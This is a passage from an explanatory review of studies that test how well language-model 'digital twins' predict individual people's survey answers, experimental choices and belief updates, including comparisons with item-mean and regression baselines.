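Park and colleagues also looked at how an interview helps. Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview, and either stated or implied it for about four in ten. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, from which a model can infer that this person has no supervisor at work. For questions about political attitudes and votes, participants stated or implied the answer only about a quarter of the time. A twin may not need the full two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted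 a random 80% of each transcript, interview twins still matched 67.1% of answers. Turning the transcripts into bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that the facts people mentioned mattered more than how they talked.

### Choices with real money

The twins did worst on the economic games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenters triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. In the other games, including the prisoner's dilemma, players also have to weigh their own earnings against other people's.

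Here the detailed personas did not improve accuracy. Predicting the average choice for every participant gives an error of 0.28, and all the prompted twins had errors between 0.27 and 0.29. The fine-tuned model had a lower error of 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

The transcripts offered a basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value but not how they behave when money and reputation are at stake. The model's default behavior may also matter. In the trust game, it sent half of its money when it had no information about a person. When it had an interview and survey answers, it sent 52% on average, while real participants sent 68%.

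In the experiments, the twins usually responded in the right direction but far too strongly. Researchers often express the effect of an experiment as

d = difference between the group averages / spread of answers within a group

The median effect among twins with interviews and survey answers was 4.9 times as large as among the participants, and among demographic twins it was 8.2 times as large. A little over a third of the exaggeration for the more detailed twins arose because twins in the same group answered too much alike, which shrank the denominator of the effect size. A researcher who used the interview twins to plan a study would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group for experiments that need between 21 and 145.

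Three of the study's researchers later founded Simile, the company that sells simulated respondents, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Academics can get the participants' survey answers on request, but not the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins and check them.

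### A public set of twins

For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025. Most of the questions came from personality scales and ability tests, and some covered demographics and economic preferences. The remaining 88 came from 16 classic experiments on how people judge and decide, and from a pricing study that asked whether participants would buy various products. The researchers gave each participant's digital twin that person's answers to the other 412 questions and had it predict the answers to these 88, which participants answered twice.

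The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, which is 88% of people's test-retest agreement of 81.72%. But random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of that agreement. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and test-retest agreement. The team tried about a dozen ways of presenting the data to several models, and accuracy was always between 68% and 72%.

In the experiments, people reproduced nearly all the classic effects, while their digital twins reproduced only about half. In one experiment, participants were given a high or low number before being asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. People's guesses normally shift toward the number they are given. About 10% of the participants gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, which left almost no room for the number to influence the twins' answers. Another question offered a vaccine with a 5% chance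 of killing the recipient, to prevent a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

The researchers called these first results encouraging and suggested treating them as a lower bound. But they had not yet compared the twins with simpler personas, so it was unclear how much the 412 answers had contributed.

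### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports a broader test by a team that included four of the six people who built the dataset. The team invited the same panel back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as sharing news online, hiring by algorithm, privacy and luxury goods. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's complete earlier record, about 128,000 characters.

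| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record made almost no difference to accuracy. It beat demographic facts by 0.002, which could easily be chance. Correlation rose by about a third, from 0.145 to 0.197, although even the higher value is low. If answers and predictions both follow bell curves, it means that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. (The model without a persona has a correlation above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

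Twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. In an extreme case, an item on how far people felt a lack of control, correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, and full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

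There is also a general reason why a weak correlation does little for accuracy. Measure answers in standard deviations from their average, and suppose that a model gets this average right. If its predictions have a spread s relative to the spread of the real answers, its average squared error is

error = 1 + s² − 2rs

If a twin predicts the average for everyone, s is 0 and the error is 1. When r is 0.2, the lowest possible error is 0.96, at s = 0.2. If the predictions vary as much as real people do, s is 1 and the error rises to 1.6, much worse than predicting the average. Accuracy uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, but the result is similar. A twin with a correlation of 0.2 can improve only slightly on the average answer, and it loses that improvement if its predictions vary too much from person to person.

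The twins' correlations tended to be higher for questions about personality, conflict and thinking skills, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, but none did better overall. Their best setup, GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, had a correlation of 0.232.

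### How much a trained statistical model could do

A correlation of 0.2 could mean that language models make poor use of what they know about a person, or that even 500 answers are of little help in predicting how someone will respond to a new question. To investigate, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost had the same records as the twins, plus some participants' answers to each new question, from which it learned to predict the other participants' answers.

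Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The records therefore seem to contain limited information about these questions, although a better method might extract more. The twins' correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only about 75.

Park and colleagues found something similar on their survey questions. Decision trees trained on 200 people's answers to a question matched 69.8% of the other participants' answers, about as many as the interview twins did. So a company with detailed customer records could use twins to get a rough idea of who will like a new product, and it would do about as well as if it had surveyed a couple of hundred customers and trained a model on their answers. If it has already surveyed many more than that, the trained model may work better.

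### Why one team reports 0.86 and the other 0.20

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 on personality for the twins with interviews and survey answers. This is not directly comparable to the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, because the two teams calculated different things. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one question at a time. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with those of the twin. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the Twin-2K-500 data, reports both kinds, as item-level and participant-profile correlation.

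A model's predictions can correlate highly with each person's answers even if the model has no information about that person. Suppose three people rate how much they enjoy holidays, ironing and visits to the dentist, from 1 to 7. The first answers 7, 3 and 1, the second 6, 4 and 2, and the third 7, 2 and 2. A model that predicts 7, 3 and 1 for everybody has a correlation of at least 0.94 with each of them, because nearly everyone prefers holidays to ironing. But its predictions don't show which person likes ironing most.

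In the economic games, whether the interviews seem to help depends on how the correlation is calculated. Within each person, the correlation was 0.48 for interview twins and 0.56 for demographic twins, which suggests that the interviews made the predictions worse. Across people, it was 0.11 for interview twins and 0.04 for demographic twins, which suggests that the interviews helped a little. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44 across people.

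The formula doesn't account for the whole difference between the teams. On personality, the interview twins' correlation falls from 0.83 within people to 0.56 across people, which is still far above 0.20. Personality scores are probably easier to predict, because each combines eight to ten answers, so it contains less noise than a single answer. The general survey questions were also closer to the information the twins already had about people than many questions in the 19 new studies were.

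### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five ways the twins misrepresent people. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins resemble one another too much. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no persona (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

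The second is stereotyping. The full twins were even closer to the demographic twins, at a distance of 0.132, which suggests that the 14 demographic facts accounted for much of how the full twins responded and that the several hundred other answers used to build them had little effect.

Both findings need careful interpretation. People's answers are noisy, so even a very good twin would differ somewhat from its person. Peng and colleagues also propose that the twins' answers should vary as much as people's do. This makes sense for simulating a population, but by the error formula above, it would make a twin with a low correlation worse at predicting individuals. On their own survey, Park and colleagues found that the decision trees' predictions varied 0.85 times as much as real answers, almost the same as the 0.87 for their most detailed twins.

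Those twins also did better on the first two distortions. Their answers matched their person's 73% of the time and matched those of a model with no persona 64% of the time. For demographic twins, the figures were 61% and 75%. The easier questions probably explain more of this improvement than the newer model does, given how little changed when Peng and colleagues switched models.

The third distortion is representation bias, which means that twins are less accurate for some groups than for others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate political views. Park and colleagues also found gaps by education and income, but the least predictable groups were also the ones whose own answers changed most over two weeks, so some of the bias may reflect how consistently people answer. The result for moderates may partly come from the scoring, because a prediction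 can never be very far from an answer near the middle of a scale. When Park and colleagues counted exact matches instead, their interview twins were less accurate for moderates than for any other political group.

The fourth distortion is ideological bias. The twins were more likely than the people they modeled to agree that others are fair and trustworthy. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They gave lower creativity ratings to ideas labeled as coming from humans.

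The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins had none of the gaps in knowledge that people had, and they tended to choose the answers that follow from logic or statistics. They failed to reproduce two well-known shopping quirks in which adding an option changes how attractive the existing ones seem. More detailed personas did not fix this in the economic games either. Park and colleagues measured how far choices lean toward whatever earns a player the most, and found no improvement over demographic twins.

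Correcting for such distortions requires knowing which way the twins will err. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five experiments. The average effect among the human participants fell within the range of error around the forecasts in all five experiments, while the average effect among the twins did so in only two.

### Equal scores from different processes

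On the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues used, the twins given both interviews and survey answers matched 72.8% of people's responses, and decision trees trained on the full sample matched 72.6%. The trees sort people by their earlier answers, without using the meaning of the questions. A score of about 73% therefore doesn't by itself show that a model thinks like the participants.

A model can answer even a simple question correctly through a process unlike the person's. The participant on disability presumably knows at once that they have no supervisor, while the model has to infer this from a remark about disability and general knowledge about people on disability.

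The twins' mistakes are more informative. Nearly all the twins answer that the United Nations has exactly 54 African members, so they are clearly not guessing as most participants did, even though their prompts told them to answer as those people. Twins are also more consistent than people. When Park and colleagues ran the twins of 200 participants twice, the twins gave the same survey answer about 95% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. If people's answers depend on what happens to come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman argue, a twin that produces answers in the same way should vary about as much. A developer could increase the model's randomness until the twins were as inconsistent as the participants, but their answers would not vary for the same reasons.

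Experiments test whether a twin responds to a change as people do, but famous experiments are weaker evidence because the model may have read about the result. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a version the researchers had newly designed.

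## How much of a twin's accuracy comes from knowing the person

A twin can get a high accuracy score by staying close to the average answer, without using anything in the persona. To measure how much a twin gains from information about the person, researchers must control for what the average answer predicts.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of people, and found only six that scored predictions against each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six compared its model with a prediction that gives everyone the average answer.

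### The parts of an answer

Suppose a survey has only two respondents, Nadia and Omar. They each rate how much they enjoy camping and opera from 0 to 100, and do so again a few weeks later.

| | First answer | Second answer | Item mean | Stable deviation | General tendency | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, camping | 90 | 70 | 60 | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| Nadia, opera | 15 | 45 | 40 | −10 | +5 | −15 |
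| Omar, camping | 30 | 50 | 60 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Omar, opera | 65 | 35 | 40 | +10 | −5 | +15 |

The item mean is the average answer to one question. On both occasions it is 60 for camping and 40 for opera. Nadia rates camping 30 points above the item mean the first time and 10 points above it the second. The average of these two deviations, +20, is the stable part, and the 10 points by which each deviation differs from that average are noise.

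Her stable deviations are +20 for camping and −10 for opera, which average +5. This is her general tendency: she gives slightly higher ratings than Omar whatever the question. The rest, +15 for camping and −15 for opera, is the person-by-item signal. It is what makes Nadia someone who likes camping and not opera, rather than someone who likes things in general. Her first answer about camping is therefore

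90 = 60 (item mean) + 5 (general tendency) + 15 (person-by-item signal) + 10 (noise)

Two answers from a real person are too few to separate their noise from their stable views this neatly. Ahn and colleagues instead estimate the size of each part across thousands of people, using its variance (the average of its squared values). For Nadia and Omar, the variance is 25 for the general tendency (6% of the total of 412.5), 225 for the person-by-item signal (55%) and 162.5 for the noise (39%).

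The usual accuracy formula barely reflects these differences. A model that predicts 60 for camping and 40 for opera for both people is off by 17.5 points on average, which gives it a score of 0.825. Adding each person's general tendency raises the score to 0.85. A perfect twin, which predicts everything stable about Nadia and Omar, scores only 0.875 because nobody can predict the noise. That is just 0.05 higher than the model with no information about either person.

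Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract the item mean from both the answers and the predictions, then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions can account for. In the example, a twin that predicts only the general tendency scores 25/412.5, or 6%, and the perfect twin scores 250/412.5, or 61%.

### Twins against the average answer

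Two of the four datasets are Twin-2K-500 and the 19 later studies by Peng and colleagues. The third is the American election survey whose answers Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict. The fourth, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments, of which 170 were used to fine-tune a model and 40 were kept for testing.

The item-mean baseline predicts each answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question.

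| Dataset | Model's accuracy (0–100) | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations that the model accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 later studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline was more accurate in all four. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's test-retest agreement, while the twins reached 89.0%. So a twin can come close to people's own consistency on this measure without distinguishing one person from another.

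The figures in the last column look small because they are squared correlations. A share of 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, about what Peng and colleagues found when they compared people on one question at a time. The election survey's higher figure comes mostly from two questions, on ideology (21%) and party (19%), while the share for patriotism was 0.05%.

The twins' success with deviations is small, but it depends on the individual. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions from the 19 studies among participants in the same study, so each person received predictions from somebody else's twin. This left the average and spread of the predictions for each question unchanged, but the share fell from 4.4% to no more than 0.036% in any of 10,000 reassignments.

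In Twin-2K-500, most of what the twins missed was stable and specific to the question rather than noise. This is the only one of the four datasets that allows a check, because its participants answered the same questions twice. Stable differences made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, with 6.4 percentage points from general tendency and 54.8 from person-by-item signal. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

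People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They missed the rest because they contain noise too. With 54.8 parts of signal to 37.5 parts of noise, an earlier answer should recover about 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody needs a twin to predict an answer already recorded, but it shows that the missing signal can be predicted from some data.

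### More information, other questions and more training

A longer persona helps a little. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 accounted for 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models accounted for less with the full record, between 2.2% and 3.4%. Much stronger models have appeared since, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that a newer model improves accuracy less than better information does.

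The kind of question made a larger difference. Participants in Twin-2K-500 said whether they supported each of ten policies. On these questions, the twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal (13.4 of 55.7 percentage points). On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered less than a hundredth of a signal nearly as large (0.4 of 49.7 points). Someone's general political outlook presumably predicts whether they support a policy much better than it predicts how they will respond to a puzzle about probability.

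Peng and colleagues had used decision trees to check how much information the records contain, and Ahn and colleagues used a simple regression that predicts deviations. The regression accounted for 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the 19 studies, two to three times as much as the twins did, so the twins failed to use some of the useful information in the records. But 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variance. The rest may not be in the records, or may not be in a form that a simple regression can use.

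In two tests, models recovered less person-by-item signal after fine-tuning on human answers. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. Its predictions for each question then varied 93% as much as people's answers did, up from 63%, so the simulated population looked more realistic. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. For a smaller model that Toubia and colleagues had trained on 500 participants, the signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points. Both models also became worse at predicting which questions get high average answers. Training on individual answers may teach a model to vary its predictions as much as people vary, even when it has no good basis for predicting how a particular person will answer.

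After ordinary fine-tuning, the SocSci210 model accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7% in new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, accounted for 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did predict individuals better when it could learn from other people's answers to the same questions, so fine-tuning doesn't always fail.

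### Whether the comparison is fair

A company that uses twins to avoid running a survey does not have the item mean, because it would have to ask people the question first, and then it would hardly need the twins. The regression also uses information the company would lack, since it learns from other participants' answers to each question. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their own study for this reason and called them "oracle" references.

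Twins can be useful even though an average beats them. Across 133 questions from the 19 studies, the twins' average predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average answers. A model that can roughly predict how the public will answer a question nobody has asked yet is valuable. Ahn and colleagues present the regression as a reference rather than a competitor on equal terms.

The reply does not make accuracy good evidence that a twin captures an individual. A fair test of that compares the twin with the same model given no persona, which needs no survey. Peng and colleagues made this comparison and found that giving the model a person's full record raised accuracy only slightly. Separating general tendency from person-by-item signal doesn't depend on comparing the twin with the baseline either. It uses people's answers to establish what there was to predict, as any test of a prediction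 must.

A better objection is that the results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The share of variance in Twin-2K-500 was 5.3% overall, but 14.3% for questions on a 1-to-5 scale and 0.9% for those on a 0-to-100 scale. The finding that twins recover a tenth of the person-by-item signal therefore applies to one set of questions, many of them from experiments on judgment. Twins would probably do better on a survey about subjects their personas cover.

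### The typical answer for a profile

Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in Europe with shorter personas. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries, with 31 facts: country, nine details of their circumstances and 21 ratings of personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then played each person and answered 15 questions about trust, politics, religion and other subjects.

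The 31 facts accounted for 19% of the variance in people's own answers. They produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's own, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. For example, many people who value tradition are not religious, but an over-determined model would make too many of them religious.

The models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer expected from someone with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the expected answer, so a model that always gave the expected answer would reach only 0.44. If Gemini resembled a person only through the profile, its correlation with that person should be about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, which is close to the observed 0.28.

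Running the model repeatedly does not reproduce how much individuals differ from what their profiles predict. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, its answers varied from run to run only 12% as much as people's answers vary around those predictions.

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no fixed persona, however detailed, can solve this problem. In their example, a resident ignores the city's text warning of a flood but leaves at once when a neighbor knocks on the door. The model predicts that no version of the warning will work if the persona includes "distrusts authorities", and that every version will work if it doesn't. They divide behavior into stable traits, the situation, and the identity that the situation brings out, such as parent or employee. Under two assumptions, they prove that a model given only a fixed persona and a situation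 cannot reproduce how a person's response differs from their group's typical response.

How much this rules out depends on what counts as the group. Unlike a one-line persona, which fits many people, a record of several hundred answers probably fits only one person, and it might include the fact that she trusts her neighbors. Twins with full records recovered some person-by-item signal, especially on policies. Harry and Feng also built a system that selects an identity for each situation, but in their tests the person-specific signal was close to zero for every system, including theirs.

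### Whether a twin's answers fit together

Psychologists usually combine several questions into a scale, such as one for anxiety, and judge the scale partly by how its questions relate to one another and to other scales. A twin might get many individual answers wrong and still reproduce these relationships.

Zhang and Ma test this in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, using a distinction from the psychologist Susan Embretson. Construct representation concerns the processes that produce people's answers, while nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other differences between people, such as whether anxious people also sleep badly.

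Their first study looked at word associations, which offer some evidence of how people organize ideas in memory. They compared people's responses to cue words about personality, stereotypes and morality with those of three language models, and drew each set as a network linking cues to responses. The networks had a similar overall shape, and their clusters overlapped more than expected by chance. But fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and the model networks. Human associations also predicted how pleasant or concrete people find a word better than the models' associations did. This study compared models with people in general and did not involve twins of individuals.

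In the second study, Zhang and Ma ran six other models on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was again between 68% and 72%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random guessing. Correlations within each person's set of answers were much higher, but predicting each item's mean for everyone can produce those too. In the 19 later studies, Ahn and colleagues found an average within-person correlation of 0.35 for the twins and 0.42 for the average of other people's answers.

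DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 classic effects in Twin-2K-500, while the other models reproduced five to seven, so the twins' excessive rationality may not be permanent.

The third study varied the information the twins were given for filling in personality questionnaires. A persona limited to information related to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, and both worked much better than demographic facts. This result and the finding about policies both suggest that a persona helps when it is relevant to the question.

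Zhang and Ma then checked whether the questions grouped into the same five traits for twins as for people. On the first questionnaire, one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, produced the expected five groups whatever the persona contained. No model passed a stricter test of whether each question contributes to its trait as strongly as it does among people. More than half of the questions differed, often because they were more strongly connected to their trait in the twins. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half differed, but people's answers to it did not divide cleanly into five traits. A twin can therefore have the right openness score even though the questions behind it relate to one another differently than they do in people.

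In the fourth study, people and twins wrote short texts in English or Chinese. Richer personas generally brought the content of the twins' English texts closer to what people wrote, but results in Chinese were mixed. Even with richer personas, the style still differed. People mentioned more specific names, places and dates than twins did, and their texts varied more in length.

### Answers that fit together too well

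*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. The personas given to the models each contained 11 facts about an employee, such as age, role and sector, but none of the employee's answers, so they were demographic personas and not full digital twins. The audit also compared the models with statistical programs that contain no language model, which Zhang and Ma did not do.

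One of these, a Gaussian copula, records how often people choose each answer and how strongly their answers to different questions are correlated. It then generates random respondents with the same patterns. The researchers scored every method from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the distribution of answers, the relationships between them and the differences between groups. The best language model scored 0.81. A copula fitted to 163 other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people whom the models were imitating scored 0.89. The comparison favors the copula, because it was fitted to human answers to the same questions and the models were not given any. Still, the result shows that a program can score well on these measures with no representation of what the questions mean.

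The models' answers were also too orderly. A common measure of how well the questions in a scale fit together is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardized form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

for k questions with an average correlation of r. Six questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.8. If a model's answers to them have an average correlation of 0.6, alpha rises to 0.9. By the usual standard, the artificial data look better than the real data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that alpha was too high in 79% of their comparisons. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting a structure that is cleaner than the human one as a failure.

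Suchecki and Florès measured the same tendency in another way, by estimating the number of independent patterns in the answers to their 15 questions. This number would be 15 if the answers to different questions were unrelated and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It was 9.7 for people and between 5.0 and 5.3 for the models.

Answers that are too orderly can mislead a researcher about causes. Among the Lithuanian employees, a better attitude to change went with more engagement (a standardized effect of 0.42), and engagement went with better performance (0.39). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16. The median language model's indirect effect was 0.42. For seven other chains of this kind, the employees' answers gave no clear evidence of an effect, but the models' combined answers showed a significant effect in four. Combining 37 models makes the sample so large that even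 tiny effects are significant, but the median model on its own still showed two significant effects.

Structural similarity also needs a baseline. For the engagement questions, the models' grouping of questions matched the human grouping with an average score of 0.86 out of 1. But the score was still 0.76 when the researchers shuffled the question labels, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. For the performance questions, shuffling lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.37, so chance does not explain the match there.

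### Why correct structure is not correct process

Suppose that Nadia's and Omar's twins are perfect, and a researcher swaps them. Each twin now gives the other person's answers, so neither matches its person. Yet every correlation between questions stays the same, because each set of answers is still intact. This correlation structure describes a population, so reproducing it perfectly does not guarantee that the twins predict individuals, let alone that they reach their answers as those individuals do.

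The copula results support the same point about process. The copula draws random numbers and adjusts them to fit a table of correlations, which is nothing like how an employee decides whether they feel engaged at work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a classifier to tell artificial respondents from real ones. It identified the language models' respondents almost perfectly but could not pick out those from a copula fitted to the full sample.

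The way a researcher requests data from a language model can create relationships between its answers. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had two models answer for 2,000 European survey participants, either one at a time or ten in a single request. The average strength of the correlations between answers was 0.19 among people. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.36 with one person per request and 0.60 with ten.

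Robinson then gave the models nine completed records, each listing a person's body mass index and daily minutes of sitting, and had them generate a tenth. When a higher index went with more sitting in the nine records, the correlation between the two was 0.96 among the people generated by another model, Qwen3.8-27B. When Robinson re-paired the same numbers so that a higher index went with less sitting, the correlation was −0.67. The personas had not changed, so the relationship came from the preceding text rather than from how a particular person lives. Studies that generate one person per request avoid this distortion, but their models may still draw a realistic correlation from stereotypes or published research.

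A mismatch in structure is stronger evidence about process than a match. If people distinguish between two kinds of question and their twins do not, the twins cannot be producing those answers the way people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a persona to one overall impression, such as "hardworking", and answer all related questions from it, but they have not tested this explanation.

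Suchecki and Florès came closer to testing how a model uses a persona by removing parts of it. When they withheld the fact that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to a question, the second most influential fact took its place in 13 of 15 cases. Deleting the three most influential facts removed about half of the variation the persona produced. So the model's answers depended on a few facts that could partly substitute for one another, whereas a respondent's answer does not depend on which facts a researcher includes in the persona.

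## Tests on new topics, new evidence and changed conditions

Suchecki and Florès changed the information a model had about a person. Researchers can also change what the model has to predict, and studies that call their tests "new" use the word in at least four senses. The examples below use Dorota, the bus driver who supports a fee for cars entering the city center.

| What is new | Example | A failure it can expose |
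|---|---|---|
| The question | Dorota has answered questions about the charge, and her twin predicts her view of parking fees | The twin can only repeat answers already in her record |
| The topic | Her record covers only transport, and the twin predicts her view of hospital funding | The twin links similar questions but has learned nothing about her that carries over to other subjects |
| The evidence | The city reports that the charge would not reduce traffic | The twin's answer doesn't depend on the considerations that hers depends on |
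| The study | Researchers run an experiment designed after the model's training ended | The twin did well on older experiments because the model had read the results |

New questions are easier to test than new evidence or changed conditions. Kinzinger and Hartmann built digital twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey and had them predict the answers to 183 questions left out of the prompt. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found in their 19 studies. But the survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment in great detail, so the prompt probably included questions closely related to many of those left out.

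A new study, such as Peng and colleagues' redesigned default experiment, can reveal when a model relies on published results. It may not test anything else, because a new experiment can still cover a familiar subject.

### From surveillance cameras to zoning

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both new topics and new evidence in *HugAgent*. They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. On a scale of 1 to 10, these participants rated their support for universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings. They also rated the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for imagined situations, such as rents falling by 15% after the zoning change. A chatbot also interviewed them, encouraging them to think aloud and asking about the reasons they mentioned.

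The models had two tasks. In the first, they inferred a person's current beliefs from the interview, for example whether more reliable technology would make that person more or less favorable to cameras. In the second, they predicted the person's ratings after an imagined change, such as a rule that footage may be kept for only two days. A predicted rating counted as correct if it was within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale.

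Eighteen participants repeated the tasks after two weeks, and Li and colleagues kept 13 after checking for consistent demographic details. These 13 gave the same answers as before 84.84% of the time on current beliefs and 85.66% on updates. With so few people, both figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points. People who come back for a retest may also be more consistent than those who don't.

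Li and colleagues then varied the information that GPT-4o had about each person.

| What the model had to go on | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| The same person on the same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| The same person on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% |
| Demographic facts only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| Another person on the same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 51.89% | 43.12% |
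| Nothing (always the most common answer) | 65.77% | 58.18% |

Compared with demographic facts, information about the same person and topic raised accuracy by 16 points on current beliefs and 23 points on belief updates. When the information was about another topic, the gain disappeared for current beliefs and fell to 5 points for updates.

Li and colleagues conclude from the comparisons, taken together, that the models match associations within a topic and do not reason consistently as one person would. One model did much better with the right person's interview than with demographic facts, so it was using individual information. Someone else's interview on the same topic did not give this benefit, so the gain didn't come just from a detailed discussion of, say, zoning. If the model had built up a general picture of how the person thinks, an interview about surveillance should also have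 helped it with zoning, but it hardly did. The other model, Qwen2.5-32B, even did better with another person's interview on the same topic than with the right person's interview on a different topic.

The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a person's views on one topic may reveal little about their views on another. Someone may oppose cameras because of privacy and support apartment buildings because their own rent is too high, and even a close friend who had heard only the first view might not guess the second. The retest figures don't show how much this matters, because the participants who took the retest knew their own opinions on all three topics. A better baseline would be how well people can predict a stranger's views on zoning after reading that stranger's interview about surveillance.

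Another problem with the updates is that the full information included survey answers as well as the interview, so changing the topic may also have removed the person's starting position. Without that position, a model can fail to predict where the person will end up even if it captures exactly how they respond to evidence.

Longer interviews didn't clearly improve accuracy. The full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points compared with only five questions and answers, although this could be chance. Accuracy on updates never changed by more than a point. In a smaller test with 23 participants, removing the first seven answers greatly reduced accuracy on updates, but replacing the later answers with unrelated remarks about the weather did not. This suggests that participants gave their most useful reasons early.

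The models were better at predicting the direction of a change than at predicting whether a change would occur. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a person's view had changed only 49% of the time, but right about the direction of change 89% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the models as averse to change because they tended to predict that a person's opinion would stay the same.

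GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may carry information across topics better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on updates among the models Li and colleagues tested with the right interview, but its score of 68.6% was still 17 points below the retest figure.

### When people read something that might change their minds

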